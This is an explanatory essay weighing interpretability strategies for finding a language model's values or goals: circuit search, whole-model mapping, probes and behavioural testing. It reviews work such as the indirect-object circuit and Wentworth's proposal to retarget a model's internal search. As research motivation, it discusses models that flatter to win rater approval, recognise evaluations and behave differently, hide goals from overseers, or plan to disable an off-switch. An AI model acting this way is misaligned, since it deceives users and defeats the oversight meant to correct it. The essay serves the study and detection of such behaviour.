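# Is searching for value-specific circuits a sound bet for interpretability research?

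## What a search for value circuits looks for, and what it competes with

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network, not only its outputs. The field exists because nobody writes a neural network's program by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A large language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no line in it specifies what goals it should have. If it has anything like goals, they are somewhere in those numbers.

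Some researchers propose searching neural networks for value-specific circuits. A value-specific circuit is a connected set of a network's components that computes how some value or goal affects what the network does. Three other lines of work compete for the same researchers and money. In whole-model mapping, researchers try to explain all of a network's computation. In work on representations, they read and edit what the network encodes without tracing the mechanisms behind it. In behavioural testing, they observe what the model does without examining its internals.

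### What researchers can read and change inside a network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a long list of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, two kinds of component update these numbers. Attention heads move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components read.

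A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Single neurons turned out to be poor places to look for features because one neuron may respond to both pictures of cats and pictures of cars, as Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting these directions overlap somewhat. A feature grows stronger or weaker along its direction. Most known features seem to be represented this way, with exceptions such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

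A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a network's activations. The common linear version estimates the probability that the property is present as $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot x)$, where $x$ is the list of activations and $\theta$ is a list of learned weights. If a probe scores well, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it, so Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, would treat a probe's result only as a hypothesis.

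Testing for use means interfering with the model while it runs. Steering adds or subtracts a direction $v$, changing the activations from $x$ to $x + \alpha v$, and the researcher checks whether the behaviour shifts. Ablation neutralises a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs.

Ablation disrupts many facts at once, because a single set of activations carries many facts, whereas activation patching changes one and keeps the rest fixed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one layer's activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that layer carries information about which landmark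 the sentence names. The language and grammar are the same in both prompts, so they don't affect the comparison. Copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the component is necessary. If two components can each do a job alone, disabling only one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time for necessity will miss both.

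A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, shallow network meant to undo superposition. It learns to rewrite activations as a sum $x \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, where the $d_i$ are directions from a large learned dictionary and nearly all the $f_i$ are zero on any given input. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the texts on which it is active. The main appeal is that nobody has to name the feature beforehand. However, the dictionary depends on the text used to train the SAE. Sharkey and colleagues report work in which SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly had no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts did. A researcher using an SAE to look for a value could therefore miss it by choosing the wrong text.

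### A circuit for one point of grammar

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example, found in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence.

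A person could do this task by listing the names, crossing out any name that occurs twice, and saying the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found heads that correspond to these three steps. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name has come up before. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) act at the end of the sentence and turn attention away from the repeated name. Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly raised the score of "Mary" over "John", then for heads that fed into those. At each stage they replaced the activations along particular paths with activations from sentences about three unrelated people.

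The finished circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. That is 18 per cent of the model's 144 heads for one grammatical behaviour. But each head matters only at certain words, so the circuit includes only 1.1 per cent of all pairs of a head and a position in the sentence. With the other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name-mover heads together, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads that do not normally do this work took over. Their circuit diagram also leaves out the MLPs, even though the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are switched off.

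The task in *Interpretability in the Wild* was easy to study, and many later papers have used the same sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives two reasons for choosing them again: the right answer is a single token, so success is easy to score, and the names, places and sentence patterns vary in controlled ways. Values lack these advantages, and it is hard to write two prompts that differ only in whether the model cares about the person it is talking to.

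### Four things called "values"

Papers that report finding "values" inside a network can be about quite different objects.

In everyday speech, a person's values are priorities, such as putting benevolence over power. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) applies this sense to language models. It describes the values a model expresses as a profile on ten dimensions, and treats that profile as the combined result of a disposition left by training and the context in the prompt. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal directions and neurons behind such priorities. They found that the values a model expresses on its own and the values a prompt asks it to express share some components and differ in others.

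Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, has a technical term that sounds the same. The value function gives the expected future reward from a given state:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s\right]$$

Here the $r_t$ are future rewards, and $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, discounts the later ones. The resulting value is a forecast of reward. A game-playing network that represents "I am winning" has an estimate of its prospects, and many training methods fit that estimate as a separate output that does not select moves.

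An internal objective, by contrast, is the criterion an agent's internal process uses to select actions. People who worry about hidden goals usually have this in mind. A network might have no internal objective and instead act on a large collection of habits. Bereska and Gavves also describe the hypothesis that a model trained to predict text can simulate agents with all sorts of objectives, so a goal found inside a language model might belong to a character it is simulating rather than to the model itself.

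Finally, researchers apply the word "value" to trained dispositions, such as refusing harmful requests. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched six language models for "value heads", attention heads tied to harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They acknowledge that some of these are matters of style, but they call all six value dimensions. A mechanism that makes answers longer is a worthwhile discovery about a model, but it is hardly what a developer asking about the model's values wants to know.

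A result about one of these objects is weak evidence about the others. If a researcher switches off the components behind refusal and the model starts to comply, the experiment explains the refusals but doesn't show whether the model is pursuing a goal. Likewise, a network could contain a value function and still act from habit. The odds of finding one object are also a poor guide to the odds of finding another. Refusal is a distinct, recognisable output that developers deliberately trained, which makes it about as convenient to study as the missing "Mary". An internal objective, if there is one, need not produce any characteristic phrase.

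### One question, four ways to answer it

Developers commonly shape an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, observes that this gives little insight into whether a model has internalised the intended values or learned to imitate them. A developer might therefore ask whether an assistant cares about users' interests or about raters' approval. The same answer usually serves both, but they conflict when a user proudly presents a business plan with a fatal flaw, because praise would please even though the user needs to hear about the flaw.

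A researcher searching for a value-specific circuit would start from cases like that one. They would look for components that represent how much a rater would like an answer, or how well it would serve the user, and trace how those components influence the choice of words. They would then patch activations between prompts that differ only in what a rater would like, to see whether the answer changes accordingly. The search would succeed if it produced a small diagram in which expected approval drives the answer and the user's welfare does not, or the reverse. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish research that identifies the roles of components from research that identifies components for given roles. Searching for value circuits is mostly the second kind, so it tends to find only values that researchers already thought to look for.

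Researchers who pursue whole-model mapping want to break the entire network into parts and work out what each part does, then use that map to answer the question about approval. The essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, states the goal as fully understanding how neural networks work, and compares the gain to a programmer's move from scattered print statements to a proper debugger. A complete map would show approval-seeking if it was there, as well as any motive other than approval or the user's interest that nobody had thought to ask about. The field is still far from such a map. The essay describes an interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018, as something the field could achieve.

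Work on representations aims to explain less than a search for circuits does. A researcher can collect answers labelled as serving the user or as merely pleasing the rater, train a probe on the activations, and run it while the assistant is in use. The researcher can also extract a direction, steer along it, and check whether the flattery stops. Neither method requires explaining how the network computes the property. Much of this work is what its practitioners call pragmatic interpretability, which judges work on model internals by its success on safety-relevant tasks and tries the simplest method first. However, the labels can fail to capture the intended property. Ma and colleagues, for example, labelled responses harmless if human annotators had preferred them and harmful if annotators had rejected them. A probe trained on such labels learns to predict what raters chose, and on its own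 it cannot separate the user's interest from the rater's approval.

Behavioural testing needs no access to a model's internals, so outsiders can apply it to a company's private model. The tester submits several hundred flawed plans, varies whether the prompt hints that a rater is reading, and counts how often the model mentions the flaw. If it does so less often when the hint is present, the developer has learned something important within a day. But the two kinds of assistant may give the same answers in every test the tester thinks of. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently.

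These approaches borrow from one another. Bereska and Gavves sort interpretability into behavioural, attributional (tracing an output to parts of the input), concept-based and mechanistic work, and a search for value circuits draws on the concept-based and mechanistic kinds. Researchers may well begin with a probe, and they have to check their circuit diagram against the model's behaviour. In practice, the approaches differ in what counts as an answer and how much effort it takes to get one.

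### The bet as a product

The point of research, according to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, is "to make big bets with big payoffs". A search for value circuits is a bet in a fairly exact sense, and its expected worth can go in one line:

$$\text{net worth} = p_{\text{exists}} \times p_{\text{found}} \times p_{\text{matters}} \times W - C$$

Here $p_{\text{exists}}$ is the chance that a compact mechanism for the value exists, and $p_{\text{found}}$ is the chance of finding it if it does. $p_{\text{matters}}$ is the chance that the finding, once made, changes a decision that cheaper methods would not have changed. $W$ is what the changed decision is worth, and $C$ is the cost of the search.

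Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that value circuits exist is 0.4, the chance of finding them if they do is 0.5, and the chance that finding them changes a decision is 0.2. The product is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04, or one chance in 25, so the search is worthwhile only if the changed decision is worth more than 25 times what the search costs. It could be, since stopping the release of a dangerous model could be worth far more than 25 times a research budget.

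People tend to argue about whether the circuit exists and give $p_{\text{matters}}$ less attention than it deserves. If a developer has already tested the assistant on several hundred flawed business plans and found that it flatters users, the developer will retrain it with or without a circuit diagram. The indirect-object circuit is a similar example on a small scale. Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of it to write misleading sentences in which "Mary" also occurs twice, and the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. They conceded that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit, given enough effort.

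This term can also change without any progress in circuit research. If better behavioural tests cut it from 0.2 to 0.05 in the invented example, the product drops to 0.01 and the required payoff rises to 100 times the cost. If models become better at recognising tests, the term rises again.

The formula is crude. It treats finding a wrong circuit the same as finding none, though a wrong circuit that reassures a developer could do real damage. It also leaves out by-products, such as tools that the rival approaches can use. Those approaches have different odds, too. A map of the whole model does not depend on the 0.4, because it would cover a value whether it was compact or spread over thousands of components, but it is less likely ever to be finished and has a much larger $C$.

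## The case for searching for value mechanisms directly

The argument for searching directly for a model's goals starts with the limits of what people can learn from its outputs. Paul Colognese, who works on detecting the objectives of AI systems, points out that two systems with different objectives can respond identically to any fixed set of inputs. Supporters of a direct search add that a goal may be a small part of a network, so researchers might find it without explaining everything else, and that anyone who found it could also change it.

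### Behaviour leaves the objective open

Take the assistant that might serve users or might please raters. Let $U(x,a)$ be how well answer $a$ to prompt $x$ serves the user, and let $R(x,a)$ be how much a rater would approve of it. If the assistant always gives the answer that scores highest on its objective, a set of tests $T$ cannot separate the two objectives whenever

$$\arg\max_a U(x,a) = \arg\max_a R(x,a) \quad \text{for every } x \in T.$$

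Suppose $T$ consists of a thousand questions about tax deadlines and bugs in code, where the correct answer both helps the user and wins approval. Passing all of them would show that the assistant is competent but would not change the odds between the two objectives, because both predict every pass. Now suppose a user submits the business plan with the fatal flaw. Frank criticism scores 9 for the user's welfare and 4 for approval, while praise scores 2 for welfare and 8 for approval. An assistant with objective $U$ would criticise the plan, and one with objective $R$ would praise it.

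An approval-seeking assistant can pass a test that uses flawed business plans if it recognises the test. It would criticise the plan because this tester approves of criticism, and adding more plans doesn't help if it recognises those too. Colognese agrees that testers should look for inputs on which rival objectives would lead to different behaviour, but he worries about the worst case, in which a capable and deceptive system produces whatever looks good to its overseers.

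Access to a model's internals solves only part of this problem. If approval and welfare rise and fall together across a researcher's prompts, activations that track one will seem to track the other, so the researcher, like the tester, needs prompts that separate them. But the researcher can also intervene on the internals, which a tester who can only write prompts cannot reliably do. For example, the researcher can raise the model's internal estimate of approval while holding the rest fixed and see whether the answer changes.

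### Why the target might be small

None of this requires an explanation of the whole network. In *Trying to isolate objectives*, Jozdien (the pen name of Arun Jose) says that most mechanistic research starts from small components and builds up. Jozdien wanted to start instead with properties of the entire model, such as whether it is optimising for anything and, if so, for what.

A thermostat shows why searching for value mechanisms directly could save effort. One stored number, the desired temperature, determines when the heating comes on, and changing that number makes the same wiring maintain a different temperature. You can read the number without knowing how the sensor works. Similarly, a chess engine has an evaluation function that scores positions and guides its search for moves.

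Engineers deliberately put the goals of those machines in a separate place, but training does not reliably do this. Jozdien allowed that a network's objective might be a specific component or might be spread over all the weights. If it were spread out, researchers would still have a single question to answer, but the mechanism they were looking for would no longer be small. Even the indirect-object circuit, which handles one point of grammar, was not especially small.

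### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth made the most ambitious version of the case in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Wentworth had noticed people proposing elaborate training schemes for this, then adding that the schemes would work better with great interpretability tools. He argued that if the tools were that good, developers could skip the scheme and edit the system's goal directly, a strategy he called "Just Retarget the Search".

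*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* rests on two assumptions:

- The model has an internal concept for something worth aiming at, such as human values or what the user intends. Wentworth expects this because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds trained in the same environment end up with roughly the same concepts.
- Training produces a general-purpose search process inside the model. Such a process accepts any goal from a wide class and looks for a way to reach it, much as a route-finder accepts any two points on a map. The route-finder can also call itself on smaller problems, such as getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento on the way to Seattle.

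Given both, researchers find the model's concept for the chosen target, find the search process, and then rewire the search, or set its input, so that it works towards that concept. In the running example, they would look for the assistant's concept of what this user needs and for the process that plans its answers. If they found that the process used expected approval as its goal, they would replace that goal with the user's needs.

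Researchers often divide alignment into choosing the right goal (outer alignment) and making sure the trained system adopts it (inner alignment). Wentworth claims that retargeting eliminates the inner problem, because researchers no longer have to rely on training to instill the goal. The outer problem remains. He didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expected that researchers would have to build the target from the model's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and would have to repeat the retargeting during training, before a half-formed search had acquired a bad goal.

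He suggested that even if the assumptions fail, a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. That follows only if dangerous capability needs such a search, and a system with enough specialised habits might do plenty of harm without one.

### Whether trained models would contain such a search

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Wentworth's essay, thought the search assumption was probably false for the systems that matter. He argued that it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and that search takes a lot of computation. A model limited to $10^{15}$ operations cannot compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then the outcome depends mostly on how it generates those few plans, and changing the criterion for choosing among them may not change much.

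Wentworth replied that good search algorithms use heuristics, which are quick estimates of how promising an option is, so they need not try everything. A system can derive many heuristics automatically by dropping constraints from a problem. If you ignore the walls of a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit gives an easy estimate of how far you have to go. That estimate works for any exit, so it is still useful when the goal changes. Wentworth also pointed to people, using one of his colleagues as an example. Over a couple of years, the colleague had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates, and he managed these unrelated tasks with the same brain. Wentworth conceded that most people spend most of their time acting out of habit.

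The two then realized that they had been imagining different systems. Shah had imagined one big search for one fixed goal, which training would fill with shortcuts specific to that goal. Wentworth had imagined a system that repeatedly calls a search routine on subproblems, and he wanted to change only the outermost call. Shah granted that a trained model could have this structure and that he saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to rely mostly on knowledge tuned to their training.

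Mark Xu illustrated the problem with shortcuts using Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Its search could in principle be retargeted, for example to maximise the number of pawns it ever has. But its rules for judging whether a move is likely to win would then be useless, and its table of solved endgames would have to be removed. On this view, a retargeted system works but is much worse at its new goal than a system trained for that goal, and so loses out to unedited rivals. Another commenter replied that an AI with general abilities has to cope with unfamiliar goals anyway, and that pursuing good goals inefficiently might be enough if developers could edit all the relevant systems. Xu thought even moderate competition would make the gap matter. His argument is strong for narrow tasks like chess but weaker for systems trained on thousands of different tasks, where a shortcut useful for only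 one goal helps less.

Shah's further objection bears more directly on whether the research is a good bet. Some rival proposals benefit even from poor interpretability tools. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and a debater who can prove only that certain neurons are active could still warn the judge that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting can't use such partial findings, because researchers who have found most of a search process but not where the goal goes have nothing to edit. Wentworth agreed that the disagreement depended on this point and the search assumption.

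A partial answer is to aim for reading a model's values without editing them. One commenter suggested that if researchers could detect a model's search process and identify its target, they could restart training with changes whenever the target was wrong, even if they could never edit it directly. Retraining is expensive, but even an incomplete reading can be useful. Evidence that approval influences the assistant's answers would justify a closer look, even if it wouldn't justify editing the model.

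### Pointing at the right concept

Retargeting also fails if the model has no internal counterpart of the concept its developers care about, or if researchers mistake something else for it. Wentworth regards this as the main bottleneck. In *The Plan* (2023), his yearly research plan, he argued that interpretability researchers keep choosing units, such as neurons, directions or simple components of the weight matrices, because they are easy to measure, and then find that each unit responds to several unrelated things. He thinks this happens because researchers impose categories on the network instead of discovering the ones it uses. Researchers also need a precise account of the human concept, or they can't check whether what they found in the model matches it.

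The translation doesn't have to be perfect, and Wentworth explains why with a bound. Let $U(a)$ be the true worth of an action and $\hat U(a)$ the model's version of it, and suppose the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. If the model picks the action $\hat a$ that maximises $\hat U$, and $a^*$ is the action that is truly best, then

$$U(\hat a) \ge \hat U(\hat a) - \varepsilon \ge \hat U(a^*) - \varepsilon \ge U(a^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

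So a concept that is slightly wrong everywhere does little harm, but one that is accurate in familiar cases and badly wrong elsewhere causes trouble, because an optimiser tends to seek out the cases where the error makes an action look best. Wentworth gives the example of a Soviet factory that made useless thumbtacks when planners counted its nails and useless lumps of metal when they weighed them. A language model's concept of a user's interests could have this flaw, because predicting how people talk about someone's interests takes less precision than acting on those interests, and training does little to refine a concept beyond what the model's tasks require.

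Wentworth's favourite example of why a model's concepts might match ours is a gas in a box. Collisions quickly wipe out almost all information about individual molecules, so only the energy, the number of particles and the volume then help to predict what the gas will do. This is true for both a human and a superintelligence, so both have reason to use those three concepts. According to the essay *alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis*, the closer a model's representations are to human abstractions, the less effort it takes to align the model with a target.

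Human values may differ from gases in this respect. A commenter on *The Plan* (2025) argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on the kind of mind that holds them, so they might not be natural to an AI with a different design. Wentworth himself guessed in 2022 that "user intention" would be easier to express in a model's internal language than "human values", which favours searching for modest targets.

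Another commenter doubted that a mind has any one place that holds its goal. He asked how anyone could edit a person to devote their life to proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. With enough neuroscience, he argued, you might get them to work on it for ten minutes, but over years their other habits, principles and interests would take over again, because those are what their values consist of. A defender of retargeting replied that he could imagine having quite different goals and make plans for them that were not much worse than his real ones. That suggests that planning ability is largely separate from goals, at least over short periods. The critic agreed about short periods, but said that over longer ones a good mathematician has to keep asking which questions are worth pursuing, and it is hard to preserve that ability while preventing the question "why am I working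 on this?" He later became somewhat more optimistic about aiming a mind at a well-defined research problem, if one could accept perhaps a tenth of its full effort, but lasting devotion to human values still looked much harder to him.

### What an internal objective should look like

To point a search at a new goal, one must first recognise the old one, and Jozdien found early on that this is hard. In *Trying to isolate objectives* he trained a small reinforcement-learning model on one reward until it had learned its environment well, giving weights $\theta_A$. He then trained it on a different reward in the same environment, giving $\theta_B$. Because the model had already learned the environment, he hoped that the difference $\theta_B - \theta_A$ would consist mainly of the change in objective. If so, subtracting that difference from $\theta_A$ should yield a model that avoids the second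 reward. He did the subtraction, briefly retrained the resulting model to repair the general damage, and saw no tendency to avoid the second reward.

The experiment was informal, and Jozdien listed several shortcuts, so the null result is weak evidence by itself. His explanation of the result is more informative. He thought the method would work only if the model derived its behaviour afresh from a goal and its knowledge of the world, whereas training had probably built much of the behaviour directly into the weights. He concluded that he should have worked out what an objective is before looking for one. A model might hold only a pointer to something outside itself, such as "whatever the raters reward", or it might have a collection of habits triggered by different situations, with no objective behind them.

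Colognese and Jozdien took up that question in a 2023 agenda. They describe an agent's internal objective as the standard its action-selection mechanism uses to pick actions that will bring about a target outcome. The mechanism may compare plans explicitly, rely on habits or do both. They expect an objective to have recognisable properties. It must contain information about the target, since otherwise it could not favour actions that reach the target. In a complicated environment, some of that information must concern the current situation. For example, to disable its off-switch, an AI would need to know where the switch is and who is guarding it. The action-selection mechanism must also use the information, which distinguishes an objective from things the model merely perceives.

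Colognese and Jozdien admit that these properties are weak, since world knowledge has them too. An assistant that cares only about its users may still track how much they like its answers, because an offended user stops listening. Its estimate of their approval would then carry information about the current situation and influence its choice of words without being its objective. Their method also cannot distinguish an agent that seeks something from one that avoids it, since both need to know where it is. They could not locate the action-selection mechanism either, and in their first tests, on networks trained to solve mazes, they assumed that it lay in the middle and later layers.

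One of their proposed measurements turned out to rest on a mistake. They had treated a probe's score as a stand-in for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A reader pointed out that a network computes its activations $h$ from its input $x$, so for any concept $C$

$$I(C;h) \le I(C;x).$$

The activations cannot contain more information about the cheese in a maze than the picture of the maze does, so a high probe score in a late layer shows only that the information is in a form the probe can easily read. Colognese and Jozdien added a correction but left open which measure is right.

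### Where the agenda stands

Wentworth still holds the view. At the end of 2025 he wrote in *The Plan* that his programme had changed little and still ends with retargeting the search, though he describes this as a typical plan among many possible ones. His daily work is on much earlier steps. He and his collaborators spent 2023 and 2024 mostly on natural latents, a mathematical account of which summaries of a physical system different observers should share, and in 2025 began looking for the next step. They understand the physical side of the theory better than they understand how a network represents what it has learned, which is the part a search for goals would need first.

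The effort is small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a 2025 survey of AI safety research, estimates that the area has one to ten full-time researchers and names Wentworth and Colognese among the people in it. It lists theories of concepts by Wentworth, David Lorell and Sam Eisenstat among the area's outputs. Work on language models has gone ahead without such a theory. Han et al. and Ma et al. looked for the components behind expressed priorities and trained dispositions, which are easier to label than an internal objective. Colognese proposed testing detection tools in auditing games, where one team tries to defeat another team's tools. Researchers have since run a broadly similar game on a language model with a hidden objective.

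## The case for mapping the whole model first

A search for a particular goal can miss anything its designers did not think of, and networks often rely on things nobody would have thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them. A small transformer trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock face) learned to use Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Suppose the assistant in the running example cares about keeping the conversation going, and not about the user's welfare or the rater's approval. A researcher who compares only welfare and approval will settle on whichever fits better and miss the real goal.

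A component's role also depends on its neighbours. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) describes a part of an attention layer that responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually affects the output only when "it", "there" or "here" came before the verb, because it works by pairing up with other parts of the layer that respond to those words. When "she" or "they" came before the verb, removing it changes little. Anyone who looked only at when it responds would miss this and call it a verb detector. Similarly, a component that tracks approval might be active whenever a rater would be pleased, but affect the answer only if other components use its output.

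Mapping the whole model matters most to a developer who wants to know that the model has no objective besides the one already found. A circuit through which the user's welfare shapes the answers doesn't rule out a second objective elsewhere. The indirect-object circuit left 13 per cent of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name unexplained. That gap is harmless, but the unexplained part of a circuit for values could include a motive that determines the answer to one prompt in ten thousand. Such a motive would barely affect a score averaged over a test set, and Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that circuits can match a model well on average but badly on individual prompts.

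### What full understanding is supposed to buy

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which helps programmers discover their own mistakes. A programmer who prints out intermediate values gets a few bits of information at a time and can easily build up a misleading picture. With a debugger, the same programmer sees several wrong assumptions at once, including some they didn't know they were making. The essay predicts that mechanistic understanding will help in the same way when outward behaviour cannot separate two hypotheses, for instance when a model may be scheming (hiding its real goal from its developers).

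The essay also argues that understanding carries over to future models, which may look very different from today's. If you fix a program by changing settings until it works, you can't predict when it will break again, whereas knowing why the fix works often lets you tell which changes would undo it. The same should be true of alignment methods, but this is mostly an argument from analogy, and a new architecture could make much of a detailed map obsolete.

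The essay argues that researchers can measure progress towards this goal. They can replace a feature's activations with ones predicted from its written explanation, or remove everything outside a circuit, and see how much worse the model performs. However, the essay concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone has proposed, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

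### Training a model to be readable

One way to get a readable network is to train it to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

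The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those the same procedure found in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, whose author worked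 on the project, contrasts such circuits of half a dozen channels and neurons with the indirect-object circuit, where each attention head alone has 64 channels.

Gao and colleagues used their explanation of a second circuit, which closes nested lists, to predict when the model would fail. The model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign that the list is nested. The average shrinks as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The researchers therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary dense models of similar ability failed on them too. This is modest evidence that what researchers learn from an unusual model carries over to ordinary ones.

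The comparison with the indirect-object circuit makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because Wang and colleagues had to explain a model that wasn't built to be explained. Weight-sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To work around this, they train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with converters between the two sets of activations, but they describe the results as preliminary.

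A map also has to cover the parts that nobody selected for study. According to the essay, randomly picked neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some encouragement, finding that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in an ordinary 70-million-parameter model.

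### Tracing computation in ordinary models

Anthropic's researchers accept some loss of rigour so that their attribution graphs work on large models. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a large dictionary of sparse features that reads the input to each MLP and predicts the output of that MLP and all later ones. They then substitute these predictions for the real MLPs to get a replacement model. For a single prompt, they draw a graph of which features influenced which others and the answer. The graph also has "error" nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The researchers have applied the method to models including one with a hidden goal.

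*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tests attribution graphs on a task that other researchers had already partly explained. Goodfire gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of years before it. Goodfire trained 589,824 features, built a graph for this one prompt and examined the most influential features.

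Many of these features made sense. Some respond just before the larger numbers in a sequence, and one of them even responded to a later date in Roman numerals. Goodfire also found features for odd and even numbers, which it had not been looking for, and such unexpected findings are the main appeal of a map. But the most influential feature for one likely answer promotes large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it promotes 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature matters only when the war starts between 1706 and 1714. Goodfire would probably have found different features if it had started from a different year. Because a graph of one prompt is only a local explanation, making a map requires a great many of them.

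A replacement model can also make errors that the original does not. Goodfire's best one had a token accuracy of 59 per cent, in line with Anthropic's results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. Using the neurons before each MLP's final matrix mixes them together made the circuits about 100 times smaller than using the MLP's output. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence removed the remaining gap with SAE features. Most researchers had assumed that neuron circuits would be hopelessly large, because single neurons respond to unrelated things. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were misleading because they used the MLP outputs.

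Their main test is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let $m$ be the average strength of that preference, $M$ the full model, $C$ the model with everything outside the circuit held at its average activation, and $\varnothing$ the model with all the candidate parts held there. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

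A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test, switching off only the circuit, which should remove the whole preference if the circuit is good. About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests. In another task, the model has to name the capital of the state that a given city is in. Small groups of neurons carried the intermediate step from city to state, and steering them changed the answer.

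Tracing this way takes much less computation because nobody has to train a dictionary first. The main finding also held when the researchers stopped using matched pairs of prompts to find the neurons, which removes one obstacle to studying values this way. But they still needed a right and a wrong verb to score the result, which remains an obstacle. Two hundred neurons are also a lot to explain for one grammar rule.

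### Taking the weights apart

Attribution graphs and neuron-level tracing follow activations, which are the results of a computation. Braun and colleagues, most of whose authors work at Goodfire, split up the weights that do the computing. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple parts plus a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each part reads the activations along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. An optimiser looks for a set of parts where only a few matter on any given input. The others must be removable in any combination, including those an adversarial search picks to do the most damage.

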